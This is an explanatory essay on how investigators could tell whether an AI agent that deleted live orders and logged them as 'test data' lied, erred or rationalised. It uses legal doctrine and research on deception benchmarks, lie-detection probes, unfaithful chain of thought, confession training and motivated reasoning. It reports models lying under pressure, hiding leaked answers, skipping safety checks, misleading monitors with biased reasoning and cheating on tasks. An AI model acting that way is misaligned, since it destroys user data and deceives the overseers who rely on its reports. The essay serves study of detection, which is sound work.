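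Whether someone acted honestly depends on more than what they believed. In *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), the UK Supreme Court restated the test for dishonesty. A court first finds out what the person actually knew or believed about the facts, then judges the conduct, given that belief, by the standards of ordinary decent people. A visitor from a country with free public transport who rides a bus without paying is not dishonest if he thinks that buses are free. A man who knowingly keeps a bookmaker's overpayment is dishonest even if he sincerely thinks it is acceptable to take advantage of bookmakers.

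The second step prevents an agent's own standards from excusing it. Suppose the agent knew the orders were live but wrote "test data" because it thought a reassuring log would do no harm. It may have sincerely believed the log was harmless, but it did not believe the entry was true.

In an earlier fraud case, *R v Landy* (1981), the court warned jurors against reasoning that because they would have known in the defendant's place, he must have known too. Anyone reading the agent's log will be tempted to reason the same way, because the agent could have found that morning's order with one query.

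### A formal definition of deception

Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, defined deception for AI agents without relying on what the agents say about themselves. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition and apply it to small games. It has three parts:

1. *Belief.* An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false.
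2. *Intention.* An agent intends to cause an outcome if getting that outcome is its reason for acting as it does. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to act differently.
3. *Deception.* One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it.

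In one of the games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. An opponent sees this and decides whether to attack, which benefits the opponent only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

The best strategy for the signaller is always to defend. An opponent who sees a defence then does best to hold off, since nine in ten defenders are strong, and to attack anyone who retreats. A weak signaller's choices look like this:

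| What the weak signaller does | What the opponent does | Signaller's points |
|---|---|---|
| Defends | Holds off | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Retreats | Attacks | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Retreats when an attack is impossible | Holds off | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The last row tests intention. If no attack could come, the weak signaller would rather retreat, so it must be defending in order to prevent an attack. The opponent acts as though it had seen a strong signaller and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one, so it falsely believes the signaller is strong. The signaller does not share that belief, so its behaviour meets all the conditions for deception.

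However, the signaller defends whether or not it is weak, so its behaviour does not depend on its type, and on this definition it believes neither that it is weak nor that it isn't. Most people would say that it knows its type, because it has seen it. This mismatch is a drawback of inferring belief from a single kind of action. The signaller still counts as deceptive, because a deceiver only has to lack the belief it creates, just as under *Derry v Peek* a statement can be fraudulent if the speaker merely has no belief in its truth.

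To apply the definition to the deleted orders, the engineers could put the agent back in the same position, but with the deletion already approved and nobody due to read the log. If the agent then leaves out the sentence about test data, it probably wrote that sentence to influence a reader. They could also show the agent that morning's order. If it deletes the table anyway, it was not acting on a belief that the data were test data. In the games, the answer is certain because a program checks every possible situation. Sahbane and colleagues accept that this may be impossible in realistic problems, where investigators would have to sample situations and could give only a probability.

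### Asking with and without pressure

Ward's definition concerns a whole strategy. Researchers have a simpler method for a single statement. They ask a model about a fact when it has no reason to misstate its view, a step called belief elicitation, and compare the answer with what it says under pressure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turned this comparison into a standard test in *The MASK Benchmark*, and developers still report results from it. Earlier tests that developers described as measuring honesty mostly measured how much a model knew, so better-informed models looked more honest.

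The benchmark has 1,500 cases, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test then runs as follows:

1. *The pressure prompt.* The model receives a realistic task in which a false statement would be useful. In the poverty case, it might have to write for a politician who wants to boast that poverty has almost vanished. Human contributors wrote these prompts, because models wrote ones full of placeholder names that looked like a test.
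2. *The neutral questions.* Away from the pressure, the researchers instruct the model only to be a helpful assistant and ask it about the same proposition three times.
3. *The consistency check.* If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, they also ask two indirect questions that depend on it. When a model's answers conflict, they record that it has no belief and do not count its statement as a lie.
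4. *The comparison.* Another language model reads each reply and records which answer it commits to. A phrase such as "some people say" commits to nothing. A program then compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, and the belief with the truth.

The first of the two comparisons in the last step gives the honesty score and the second gives the accuracy score. They can come apart in either direction, as the agent and its table illustrate:

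| Belief about the orders (which are live) | Statement | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: they are live | Matches | Accurate and honest | The agent reports live orders and stops |
| True: they are live | Contrary | Accurate and dishonest | The agent writes "test data" so that nobody will object to the deletion |
| False: they are test data | Matches | Inaccurate and honest | The agent writes "test data" because a row named Test User misled it |
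| False: they are test data | Contrary | Inaccurate and dishonest | The agent wants to avoid the job and says the orders are live, which happens to be true |

The case in the last row would not support a claim for deceit, because *Derry v Peek* requires a false statement. An engineer should still worry about it, because the agent tried to mislead and told the truth only by mistake.

In the 2025 results, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the most often explicitly honest, at 47.6%. The remaining cases were mostly evasions or cases in which the model had no consistent belief. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so these cases do not lower it, and it overstates the honesty of weak models. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in only 13.1% of cases but was explicitly honest in only 13.9%.

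Larger models were more accurate but also lied more. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. This is partly because small models often have no belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left those cases out, the link between size and lying weakened, and it disappeared under a stricter measure that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts.

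The stricter measure also matters to an investigator who wants to rerun an agent. Over ten attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once in 42.1% of cases and GPT-4o in 63.0%, so one honest answer on a rerun is weak evidence that the original answer was honest.

Scores have since risen a great deal, though not steadily. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored about 73% on the same scale, though on a slightly different set of questions. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more likely to write that the moon landing was fake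 or that aliens built the pyramids when operator instructions steered it that way.

### What the comparison misses

It is debatable whether Mythos 5.1 lied about the moon. To lie, a speaker must intend someone to accept the statement as true, and an operator who asks for a conspiracy theory may want entertainment. Ren and colleagues try to build this intention into their prompts by avoiding obvious fiction and choosing tasks, such as press statements, where somebody could plausibly be misled. They do not check for it in each case, so an investigator who finds a contradiction between a model's statement and its belief still needs Ward's test of intention.

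A model can also mislead people without saying anything false. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks in which the solution had been left in the files, and checked whether they told the user where their answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. MASK excludes omissions like this, so a model can score high on it and still deceive people a good deal.

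When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdict matched the automated one in 86.4% of them. That is adequate for comparing models over 1,500 cases, but it would be a poor basis for accusing an agent of lying in a single case.

Agents are also harder to test because they collect evidence as they work. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offer new evidence, since these might change what the model believes as well as what it says. In the agent's session, the evidence is a table name and a few rows. A fair, neutral question has to include all of it and leave out the instruction to clear old data. The engineers might give this material to a fresh copy of the model and ask what the table contains. If the copy also answers "test data", the original sentence was probably sincere.

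If the copy says that the orders could be live, two explanations remain. The original agent may have thought so too but written something else, or its wish to finish the task may have changed how it read the rows, so that it believed what it wrote. Neither this comparison nor a simple count of contradictions can distinguish between the two.

### Lies and hallucinations inside a network

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model produces without any aim to mislead. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, looked for the difference between hallucinations and lies inside the network, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They began with two probabilities:

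P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | intent to lie)

Here P(truth) is the probability that the model answers a plain question correctly. The second formula uses the probability of a correct answer when the model has a reason to give a false one, because someone has told it to lie or because lying would serve its goal. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital 95 times in 100 when asked plainly, and 5 times in 100 when told to lie, its hallucination rate on that question is 5% and its lying rate is 95%. The formulas work only for questions the model can answer, because a false answer to a question it would get wrong anyway doesn't show whether the model was honest.

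The researchers then compared the network's internal states when it gave true answers, hallucinated or lied. The three groups separated, more clearly in later stages of processing, and hallucinations were closer to true answers than lies were. We would expect this if a hallucinating model does roughly what a truthful one does but gets the answer wrong.

The researchers could also interfere with the model's lying. When it had to lie about Australia's capital, answers such as Sydney and Melbourne appeared in its middle layers while it was still processing the formatting markers that come before its reply. The lying depended largely on a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. The researchers tested questions that the model rarely got wrong when asked plainly but nearly always answered falsely when told to lie. When they switched off 12 of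 its 1,024 heads, its rate of lying on these questions fell to about its normal error rate.

These results come from small models, and in most of the experiments the prompt openly demanded a lie. The network's state may therefore reflect the instruction as much as the lying, whereas an agent that decides to mislead its engineers has received no such instruction. Huan and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a simulated salesman that had a motive to lie about its product but no order to do so. When they adjusted its internal states in the direction they associated with honesty, it became more honest and somewhat worse at selling, so instructed and self-serving lies probably have something in common inside the network. This is evidence that honest error and lying can differ internally, but investigators can't yet use it to decide which one occurred in a commercial agent.

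### Reading the chain of thought

Checking the chain of thought takes no new experiment. The investigator looks for a conflict between the reasoning and the final statement or action, and sometimes the conflict is plain. On MASK, Mythos 5.1 recognised in its reasoning that a claim was false, judged the requested text to be "low-harm", and wrote it anyway. This establishes what the model believed, which is the first step of the *Ivey* test. The model's opinion about harm, like the man's opinion about bookmakers, has no bearing on whether it believed the claim.

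If a model's logged reasoning contradicts the belief it stated, that is strong evidence that the statement was insincere, because a model seldom has a reason to invent such reasoning. Reasoning that supports the stated belief is much weaker evidence of sincerity, because a dishonest model that expected someone to read the log would produce it too.

Researchers measure how much a model's written reasoning leaves out by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. So we cannot infer that the agent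 had no doubt about the orders just because its log contains none.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its thinking and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Being able to control what appears in its thinking doesn't mean the model habitually does so, and Anthropic's automated audit scored it as less prone to misleading reasoning than Mythos 5, though slightly more prone than Opus 5.

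### Asking the model afterwards

An investigator can also continue the session and ask the agent whether it believed what it wrote. This gets a direct answer from the same copy that took the action, with the whole session still in its context.

After each answer GPT-4o gave under pressure, Ren and colleagues asked it whether that answer was true. They designed this follow-up to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of the character it had been playing. Excluding evasions, the model's reports agreed with the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases.

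The 83.6% agreement rate needs a baseline. GPT-4o lied about twice as often as it was explicitly honest, so a respondent that always confessed would have agreed with the verdict in about 67% of cases. The questions clearly recovered some real information, but less than one would infer from the 83.6% alone.

The main weakness is that the model may stay in character. One group of MASK cases tests whether a model will repeat a falsehood when questioned in the same role, and many do. There is also the opposite risk of a false confession, because models often agree with whatever a user seems to think. An angry "You knew those orders were live, didn't you?" may produce a confession from an agent that didn't know. The engineers should ask what the agent thought the table contained before telling it what happened. They should also put the same question to agents whose deletions were correct, because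 a confession is worthless as evidence if those agents confess too.

### Probes for deception

While the probes described earlier sort sentences into true and false, researchers train a deception probe to tell a network's honest answers from its deceptive ones. It then scores how deceptive a new response looks. Using the probe requires access to the network's internals, which a model's developer has but its customers usually don't.

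Deception probes can perform very well on their own test sets. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes and tested them on role-playing and on a model that conceals insider trading. In a comparison of studies, Huan and colleagues report that these probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%. They add that this is not enough for a robust defence, because the probes may not work in new situations and may respond to text about deception rather than to deception itself. For example, an agent that reads a fraud report for its job could trigger a false alarm.

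Even a 1% false alarm rate is high when lies are rare. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, a probe like this raises about ten false alarms for each lie it catches. A flag is stronger evidence in an incident that already looks suspicious, as the deletion does, but the engineers would still want to see how the probe scores the same agent on harmless clean-up jobs. Cooney's doubts about lie detectors apply here too, and a probe is better used for choosing which logs to read than for judging whether the agent lied.

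### Training a model to confess

Asking a model about its conduct would work better if the model had nothing to gain by covering up. OpenAI tried to arrange this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answers, it is asked to write a separate confession reporting how well it followed its instructions and where it fell short. During training, a separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated on a task keeps its reward for the task and gains more by admitting that it cheated.

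The arrangement resembles a promise to a witness that his evidence cannot be used against him. It rests on the assumption that telling the truth is easier than inventing a cover story that fools the judge. OpenAI found some support for this, especially for flagrant misconduct. It trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

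This number combines how often the model misbehaves with how often it hides the misbehaviour. A model that rarely misbehaves would score well even if it never confessed. In the case of the deleted orders, the misbehaviour has already happened, so the engineers need to know the rate of hiding by itself.

A model can also confess only what it noticed. If the agent sincerely took the orders for test data, it has nothing to confess, and its report of no wrongdoing is honest but wrong. Confessions are therefore more useful for exposing lies than for finding mistakes. When a model that confesses reliably reports no wrongdoing, that is evidence of an honest error, provided its confession training carries over to the kind of job in question.

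A model's report about itself may also be just a habit learned in training. According to Anthropic, the worry that Mythos 5.1 raises most often about its own circumstances is that its self-reports may not be valid, and it often remarks that it might describe itself positively only because it was trained to. The same doubt applies to training a model to admit fault, since a judge that rewards admissions too freely will produce a model that apologises for things it did not do. To detect this, researchers have to count false confessions as well as failures to confess.

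### Sincere reports that get the reasons wrong

The engineers will probably ask the agent what it believed and why it deleted the table. Suppose it answers that it saw a customer named Test User. That explanation might be false even if the agent is trying to tell the truth.

Lord Halsbury noticed the same problem in people. To win his case, Peek had to show that the claim about steam had led him to buy the shares. Lord Halsbury doubted that anyone could "so far analyse his mental impressions" as to say which fact in a prospectus had persuaded him. Even when asked directly in court, under oath, Peek gave answers that did not fit well with his having relied on the claim.

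Models illustrate this more clearly because researchers can inspect the process the model is describing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. It had no apparent motive to mislead anyone. Most likely, it had learned how people explain addition and had no access to how it added.

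In the experiments with hints, a model that follows a professor's hint but gives other reasons for its answer may be concealing the hint, or it may not know that the hint made the difference. The low rates at which models acknowledge the hints fit both explanations. A false account of one's reasons is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so showing that the account is false does not show that the model lied.

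An investigator therefore has to treat "I thought the orders were test data" and "I deleted them because of the Test User row" as separate claims. The neutral questions test the first. To test the second, the engineers can rename the customer in that row and run the agent again from the same point. If it deletes the table just as readily, the row was not its reason, but the agent may still have believed everything it wrote.

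## Beliefs kept false by avoiding the evidence

Suppose the agent had read forty rows of the order table instead of a few. Many had working postcodes, several had payment references, and in one a customer asked where her parcel was. The agent wrote beside each of these that good test data looks realistic, and then it deleted the table. When the engineers asked it neutral questions afterwards, it answered "test data" every time. The agent did not lie, according to the tests for sincerity, but it had explained away all the evidence against its belief, and that belief let it finish the job.

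This is biased reasoning, or reading evidence selectively in favour of the conclusion that lets the task continue. Psychologists and many AI researchers call it motivated reasoning. A different agent might have suspected that the orders were live and left the newest row unread to avoid finding out. Courts have rules for people who refuse to look at evidence, but those rules work less well for people who look at it and explain it away.

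### Wilful blindness in court

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the American test in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a dispute about deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply fryers to SEB's American competitor Sunbeam. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that the design was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and reported no infringement.

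SEB sued Pentalpha for leading other companies to infringe the patent, a claim that requires proof that Pentalpha knew of the infringement. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent when sales began. A lower court thought it enough that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court found that standard too weak, but it upheld the verdict by applying the doctrine of wilful blindness from criminal law. A wilfully blind defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately takes steps to avoid learning of it. According to the law firm Finnegan's summary, the court could see no motive for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

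Both requirements make wilful blindness harder to prove than recklessness. The agent that went ahead while 90% sure it was working with test data may have been reckless, but it was not wilfully blind, because it did not think the orders were probably live.

Section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code* instead treats a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". He need not have taken any step to avoid the truth. Delaware has enacted this rule almost word for word, in the Delaware Code's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025). Missouri copied the Code's definition of knowledge but left this rule out. In *State v. Nations*, which Open Casebook reproduces, a Missouri court read that definition literally and so excluded people who deliberately avoided learning a fact.

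Under the exception for actual belief, the agent that suspects the orders are live and won't look counts as knowing, but the agent that read forty rows and explained them away does not, because it had talked itself out of its suspicion. A defendant therefore does better under this rule if he succeeds in deceiving himself.

Proving deliberate avoidance is also difficult, because the main evidence is a check that did not happen. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes a sign of it in companies that also suits agents. The company had a check available that took almost no effort and was almost never wrong, and it deliberately either skipped the check or set up its systems so that nobody would run it. Examples include switching off a search index known to hold incriminating records and filtering out alerts from a reliable compliance system. A query for the newest order is easy and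 reliable enough to qualify. But an agent that never thought of the query was at most careless, so the engineers would need evidence that it skipped the query deliberately, such as a log entry showing that it considered the query and rejected it because the answer might stop the job.

### The sincere shipowner

"The Ethics of Belief" (1877), by the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford, describes a shipowner who talks himself out of a suspicion. He is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old and has often needed repairs, and people have suggested to him that it may not be safe. An overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages, trusts Providence to look after the families on board, and puts aside his suspicions about the builders. He is sincerely convinced that the ship is safe by the time it sails, but it sinks and he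 collects the insurance.

Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had "no right to believe" it on the evidence he had. Clifford added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since what he did wrong was to form his belief the way he did.

The usual objection is that people cannot choose what to believe, so nobody should blame them for it. The philosopher Rik Peels has argued that someone who believes the opposite of the truth can have a full excuse for acting on that belief. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) puts two of his examples into a system of logic. In one, a man hears news that bears on a chocolate bar in his house, does not take it seriously, and leaves it out of what he considers true. The logic can represent this, but it does not settle whether he was entitled to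 ignore the news, which is the question Clifford cared about.

Clifford's verdict still holds against the objection if we apply it to what the shipowner did. He could have ordered the overhaul, and he still had doubts when he decided against it. His sincerity is a good defence to a charge of lying and, under section 2.02(7), to a charge of knowing that the ship was unsafe, but it doesn't excuse how badly he dealt with his doubts. An investigator can look for the same moment in an agent's log by finding where the agent first raised the possibility that the orders were live and reading what it did next.

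A better table name is also unlikely to help an agent that explains away forty rows, because it will probably explain away the name too.

### When avoiding knowledge is as bad as having it

Courts usually justify the doctrine of wilful blindness by saying that people who avoid knowledge are as much to blame as those who have it. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), as quoted by the legal research company Alexi, an appeals court called deliberate ignorance and knowledge "equally culpable". It added that in ordinary speech we "know" many things we are not completely certain of.

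The majority in *Global-Tech* relied on the same claim about blame and on the doctrine's long history in the courts. Justice Kennedy dissented and found neither reason convincing. He doubted that a defence lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying is as bad as one who knowingly presents false testimony.

The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch's theory in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) can handle this example. He argues that wilful ignorance is only sometimes as bad as knowledge, depending on how seriously the person breached a duty to inform himself before acting. A courier who won't open a suitcase because he wants to be able to deny knowing about the drugs has breached that duty badly, but one who leaves it shut because the owner has threatened his children has a much better reason. The defence lawyer's role gives her a reason not to press her client too hard, so she may have breached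 no duty at all.

One reply to Sarch is that the courier who refuses to look might have refused to carry the drugs if he had known. The courier who knows has shown that he would carry them anyway, which seems worse even if the first had no excuse for not looking. Sarch's defenders can answer that avoiding a fact because it would have stopped you is a way to keep your scruples from affecting what you do. That answer works for deciding how much to blame someone, but it does not remove the difference between the two men.

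We can rarely find out what a person who acted in ignorance would have done if he had known the truth. But engineers can return an agent to the point before the deletion and tell it that the orders are live. If it stops, making it run the query would have prevented the loss. If it deletes the orders anyway, its ignorance made no difference, and the engineers have a more serious problem.

### Do models avoid finding out?

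*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether models decline to read safety evidence. Each model had to decide whether to launch a system in a field such as health care or fraud detection, and could read the evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling scored zero. Reading the evidence could lower the score by up to 60 points.

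Skipping the evidence can be sensible here. Suppose there is a probability *p* of a fault, that any fault the model misses makes the launch fail, and that any fault it finds leads it to cancel. If reading costs *c* points, the expected scores are:

launch without reading: 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p*

read first: 100(1 − *p*) − *c*

Reading the evidence is worthwhile when 150*p* is greater than *c*. If *c*, the deduction for reading, is 60 points, then *p*, the chance of a fault, has to be above 40%. A model that skips the evidence when that chance is 10% may simply have calculated that reading would lower its expected score.

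In 50 scenarios, Tafveez independently varied the points needed to read the evidence and the reasons a model might not want to know what it said. All four models always read the evidence when doing so required no points and created no obligations. When reading it required 60 points, the rates ranged from 18% for OpenAI's o3 to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8. Tafveez then removed the points requirement but added a duty to fix any problem, with the possibility that the project would be delayed or cancelled. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still always read the evidence, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time and o3 only 40%. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, the rate rose to 86% for o3 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

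Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly protecting their expected score, not avoiding the duties that come with knowledge. That seems right for three of them. But this motive may not excuse them, since Pentalpha would have an odd defence if it said it withheld information from its lawyer only to protect its sales.

People are often wilfully blind to protect something they stand to gain, so o3's behaviour may be closer to wilful blindness than Tafveez allows. That depends on whether o3 avoided asking for the evidence because of what it might show or only because the request might trigger a review. The experiment does not distinguish between these reasons.

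The models' own explanations don't settle the matter either. A grader found no case in which a model said it skipped the evidence because it wanted to stay ignorant. But the grading rules put any explanation that compared costs and benefits in another category, and every prompt supplied numbers to compare. The models also cited probabilities much more than they acted on them. Raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased how often they read the evidence by at most 21 percentage points. Each case was a single decision in which the prompt openly offered the evidence, whereas an agent in a long session has to notice for itself that a check is missing.

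### Learning to argue for a conclusion

Biased reasoning is easier to produce in the laboratory. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) produced it through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. They rewarded a small model, Llama 3 8B, for a habit such as recommending an immediate payoff over a larger, later one. Then they gave it written principles that called for the opposite and asked it to reason through them.

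As training went on, the models followed the principles less and increasingly argued that the principles supported the behavior they had been trained toward. One model, trained to comply with harmful requests, concluded that writing a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism. The effect appeared whether the researchers had rewarded caution or risk-taking, so it does not depend on the trained habit being dangerous. A larger model scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand and matched the larger model's score exactly on 27 and to within a point on 46.

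Howe and Carroll distinguish this from reasoning that hides what drove the model's answer. A chain of thought can accurately record how the model reached its answer and still be biased, so tests for concealment would miss the bias.

Biased reasoning can also persuade whoever reads it. A small monitoring model often correctly flagged an answer as breaking the principles when given only the answer, then approved it when also given the reasoning. These cases became more common as training continued. A stronger monitor was misled in at most 2 of about 60 cases. Anyone investigating a deletion could guard against this by judging the commands and their results before reading the agent's explanation.

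The experiments differ greatly from commercial practice. They used one small model, were each run once, and rewarded only behaviour that the principles opposed. The main prompts also asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which encourages rationalisation. When the researchers told the model simply to follow the principles, biased reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

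In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for the bias inside the network. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and counted a model's reasoning as motivated if the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer. A probe that read the network's state before the model wrote any reasoning could partly predict the switch. Given one motivated case and one other, it picked out the motivated one 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than a small language model that read the whole text.

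In one model, the reasoning text never mentioned the hint, but a probe could recover the hinted answer almost perfectly at the start, hardly better than chance in the middle, and almost perfectly again near the end. This fits a model that settles on its answer early and then produces reasoning that leads to it. But switching answers is an imperfect sign of bias, because some of the hints said that an expert favoured an answer, and deferring to an expert can be reasonable.

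### Biased reasoning in Anthropic's models

Anthropic began measuring biased reasoning across its models after several of them attacked real systems during security exercises. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) names motivated reasoning as one of two likely failures, but the company had not yet established whether the models knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real.

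The measurements followed in September. Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios that tempt a model to justify crossing a limit, for example by publishing a malicious software package during a hacking exercise. It ran each scenario five times per model, and another model scored the reasoning from 1 (least biased) to 10 (most biased).

| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Seven older models, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 | about 4.5 to 5.9 | about 5 to 7 |
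| Mythos Preview | about 2.4 | 1 |
| Mythos 5 | about 4.1 | 4 |
| Opus 5 | about 1.7 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 1.6 | 1 |

The newest models do best, though Mythos 5 was clearly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview, and even Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had a few high scores. Anthropic chose scenarios that had drawn biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other released models, which probably makes those models look somewhat worse than the others. Every scenario was simulated, so a model that concluded "this is a simulation" was right. On Clifford's view, it may still have reasoned badly, as a shipowner may have even if his ship arrives safely, but a grader may find it hard to tell a biased argument from a good one when both reach the truth.

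To test a possible remedy, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning, with a mean score of about 5.2, and trained a copy with more alignment environments. These are practice tasks that teach a model to respect limits. Some are impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. The copy's mean fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, which had continued from the same point without the extra tasks. Anthropic had left out early versions of these tasks partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. The result is good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning, although it comes from one pair of models and the same 12 scenarios.

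The cause is less clear. A classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for recent models. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the rewards were not steadily reinforcing such reasoning. In 42% of the flagged episodes for Mythos 5, the model argued that the tests would not check for a violation, and in only 0.5% it dismissed the situation as unreal. Anthropic suspects that flawed tasks, which a model can complete only by cheating, contribute to misbehaviour in general. When it trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating, the model became willing to take harmful actions to succeed. That experiment does not show that such tasks cause biased reasoning, and Anthropic has found no single root cause.

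### Telling the three cases apart

An agent that weighs evidence badly, one that avoids it and one that only pretends to believe may all write the same sentence about test data. They should respond differently to further tests:

| Test | Biased weighing | Deliberate avoidance | Pretence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask neutrally what the table holds | "Test data" | Admits that the orders may well be live | Often "live orders" |
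| Show a fresh copy each row the agent read, one at a time | The copy takes many of them for live orders | The rows may settle little, because the agent stopped looking | The copy takes many of them for live orders |
| Offer the newest row at no cost | Reads it, but may explain it away | Declines if the answer could stop the job, and otherwise reads it | The row tells it nothing new |
| State beyond doubt that the orders are live | Usually stops | Usually stops | Carries on, unless it thinks someone has caught it |

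No single row of the table is decisive. For example, an agent that carries on after the last test may have believed its own account and not cared whether the orders were live.

Investigators are best equipped to detect biased weighing. They can show fresh copies of the agent the evidence piece by piece, as Anthropic did with transcripts from the incidents, to see whether the agent read it differently in the middle of its task. The copies need any legitimate background the agent had. If a manager had told the agent that the table was for testing, for example, it would have had a good reason to read the rows differently. Probes may eventually help, but Mirtaheri and Belkin have tested theirs only on small models answering multiple-choice questions.

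Investigators can test for pretence with the neutral questions, follow-up questions and deception probes already described, though all of these have weaknesses. Deliberate avoidance is the hardest to establish. Tafveez's method is the right kind of test, because it keeps the check effortless and changes only what the agent must do about the result. But a developer would have to build it into long tasks where nobody points out the check.

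Within a session, an agent may also start with a real suspicion, avoid the check that would confirm it, and end up sincerely convinced that nothing is wrong, as the shipowner did. Whether its log entry was a lie depends on what it believed when it deleted the orders. The earlier suspicion still counts against the agent, because it had a reason to check while the orders were still there.

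## What a careful system would have believed and checked

Even if the engineers are satisfied that the agent believed the orders were test data and had not talked itself into that belief, the agent may still have been careless. Perhaps it was more confident than a few rows could justify, or it was about as confident as it should have been but skipped a check that the possible loss called for. Courts judge both faults by asking what a reasonable person would have believed and done. For an AI system, investigators can measure much of this, because the system makes the same kind of decision thousands of times and its owner can count the errors.

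### Confidence and track record

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The statistician A. P. Dawid gave a strict definition in 1982, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other percentage.

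Suppose an agent deletes 1,000 tables in a year and is 95% confident each time that nobody needs the data. If it is calibrated, it will be wrong about 50 times. The exact number depends on luck, and if the errors are independent of each other, its standard deviation is:

√(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 6.9

A calibrated agent would therefore usually make between about 36 and 64 errors, so fifty errors are no sign of overconfidence. If the lost orders are among those fifty, the agent made a calibrated error, meaning one of the kind and frequency that its confidence implied. Ninety errors would be almost six standard deviations above the expected number. Luck would almost never produce that many, and an agent that made them should have been 91% confident.

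This calculation can mislead if the errors have a common cause. Suppose the tables come in 50 groups of 20 with similar names, and the agent is always right or wrong about a whole group at once. The standard deviation is then about 31, and 90 errors could easily be bad luck. An investigator should find out whether one confusing naming scheme caused many of the errors before concluding that the agent is overconfident in general.

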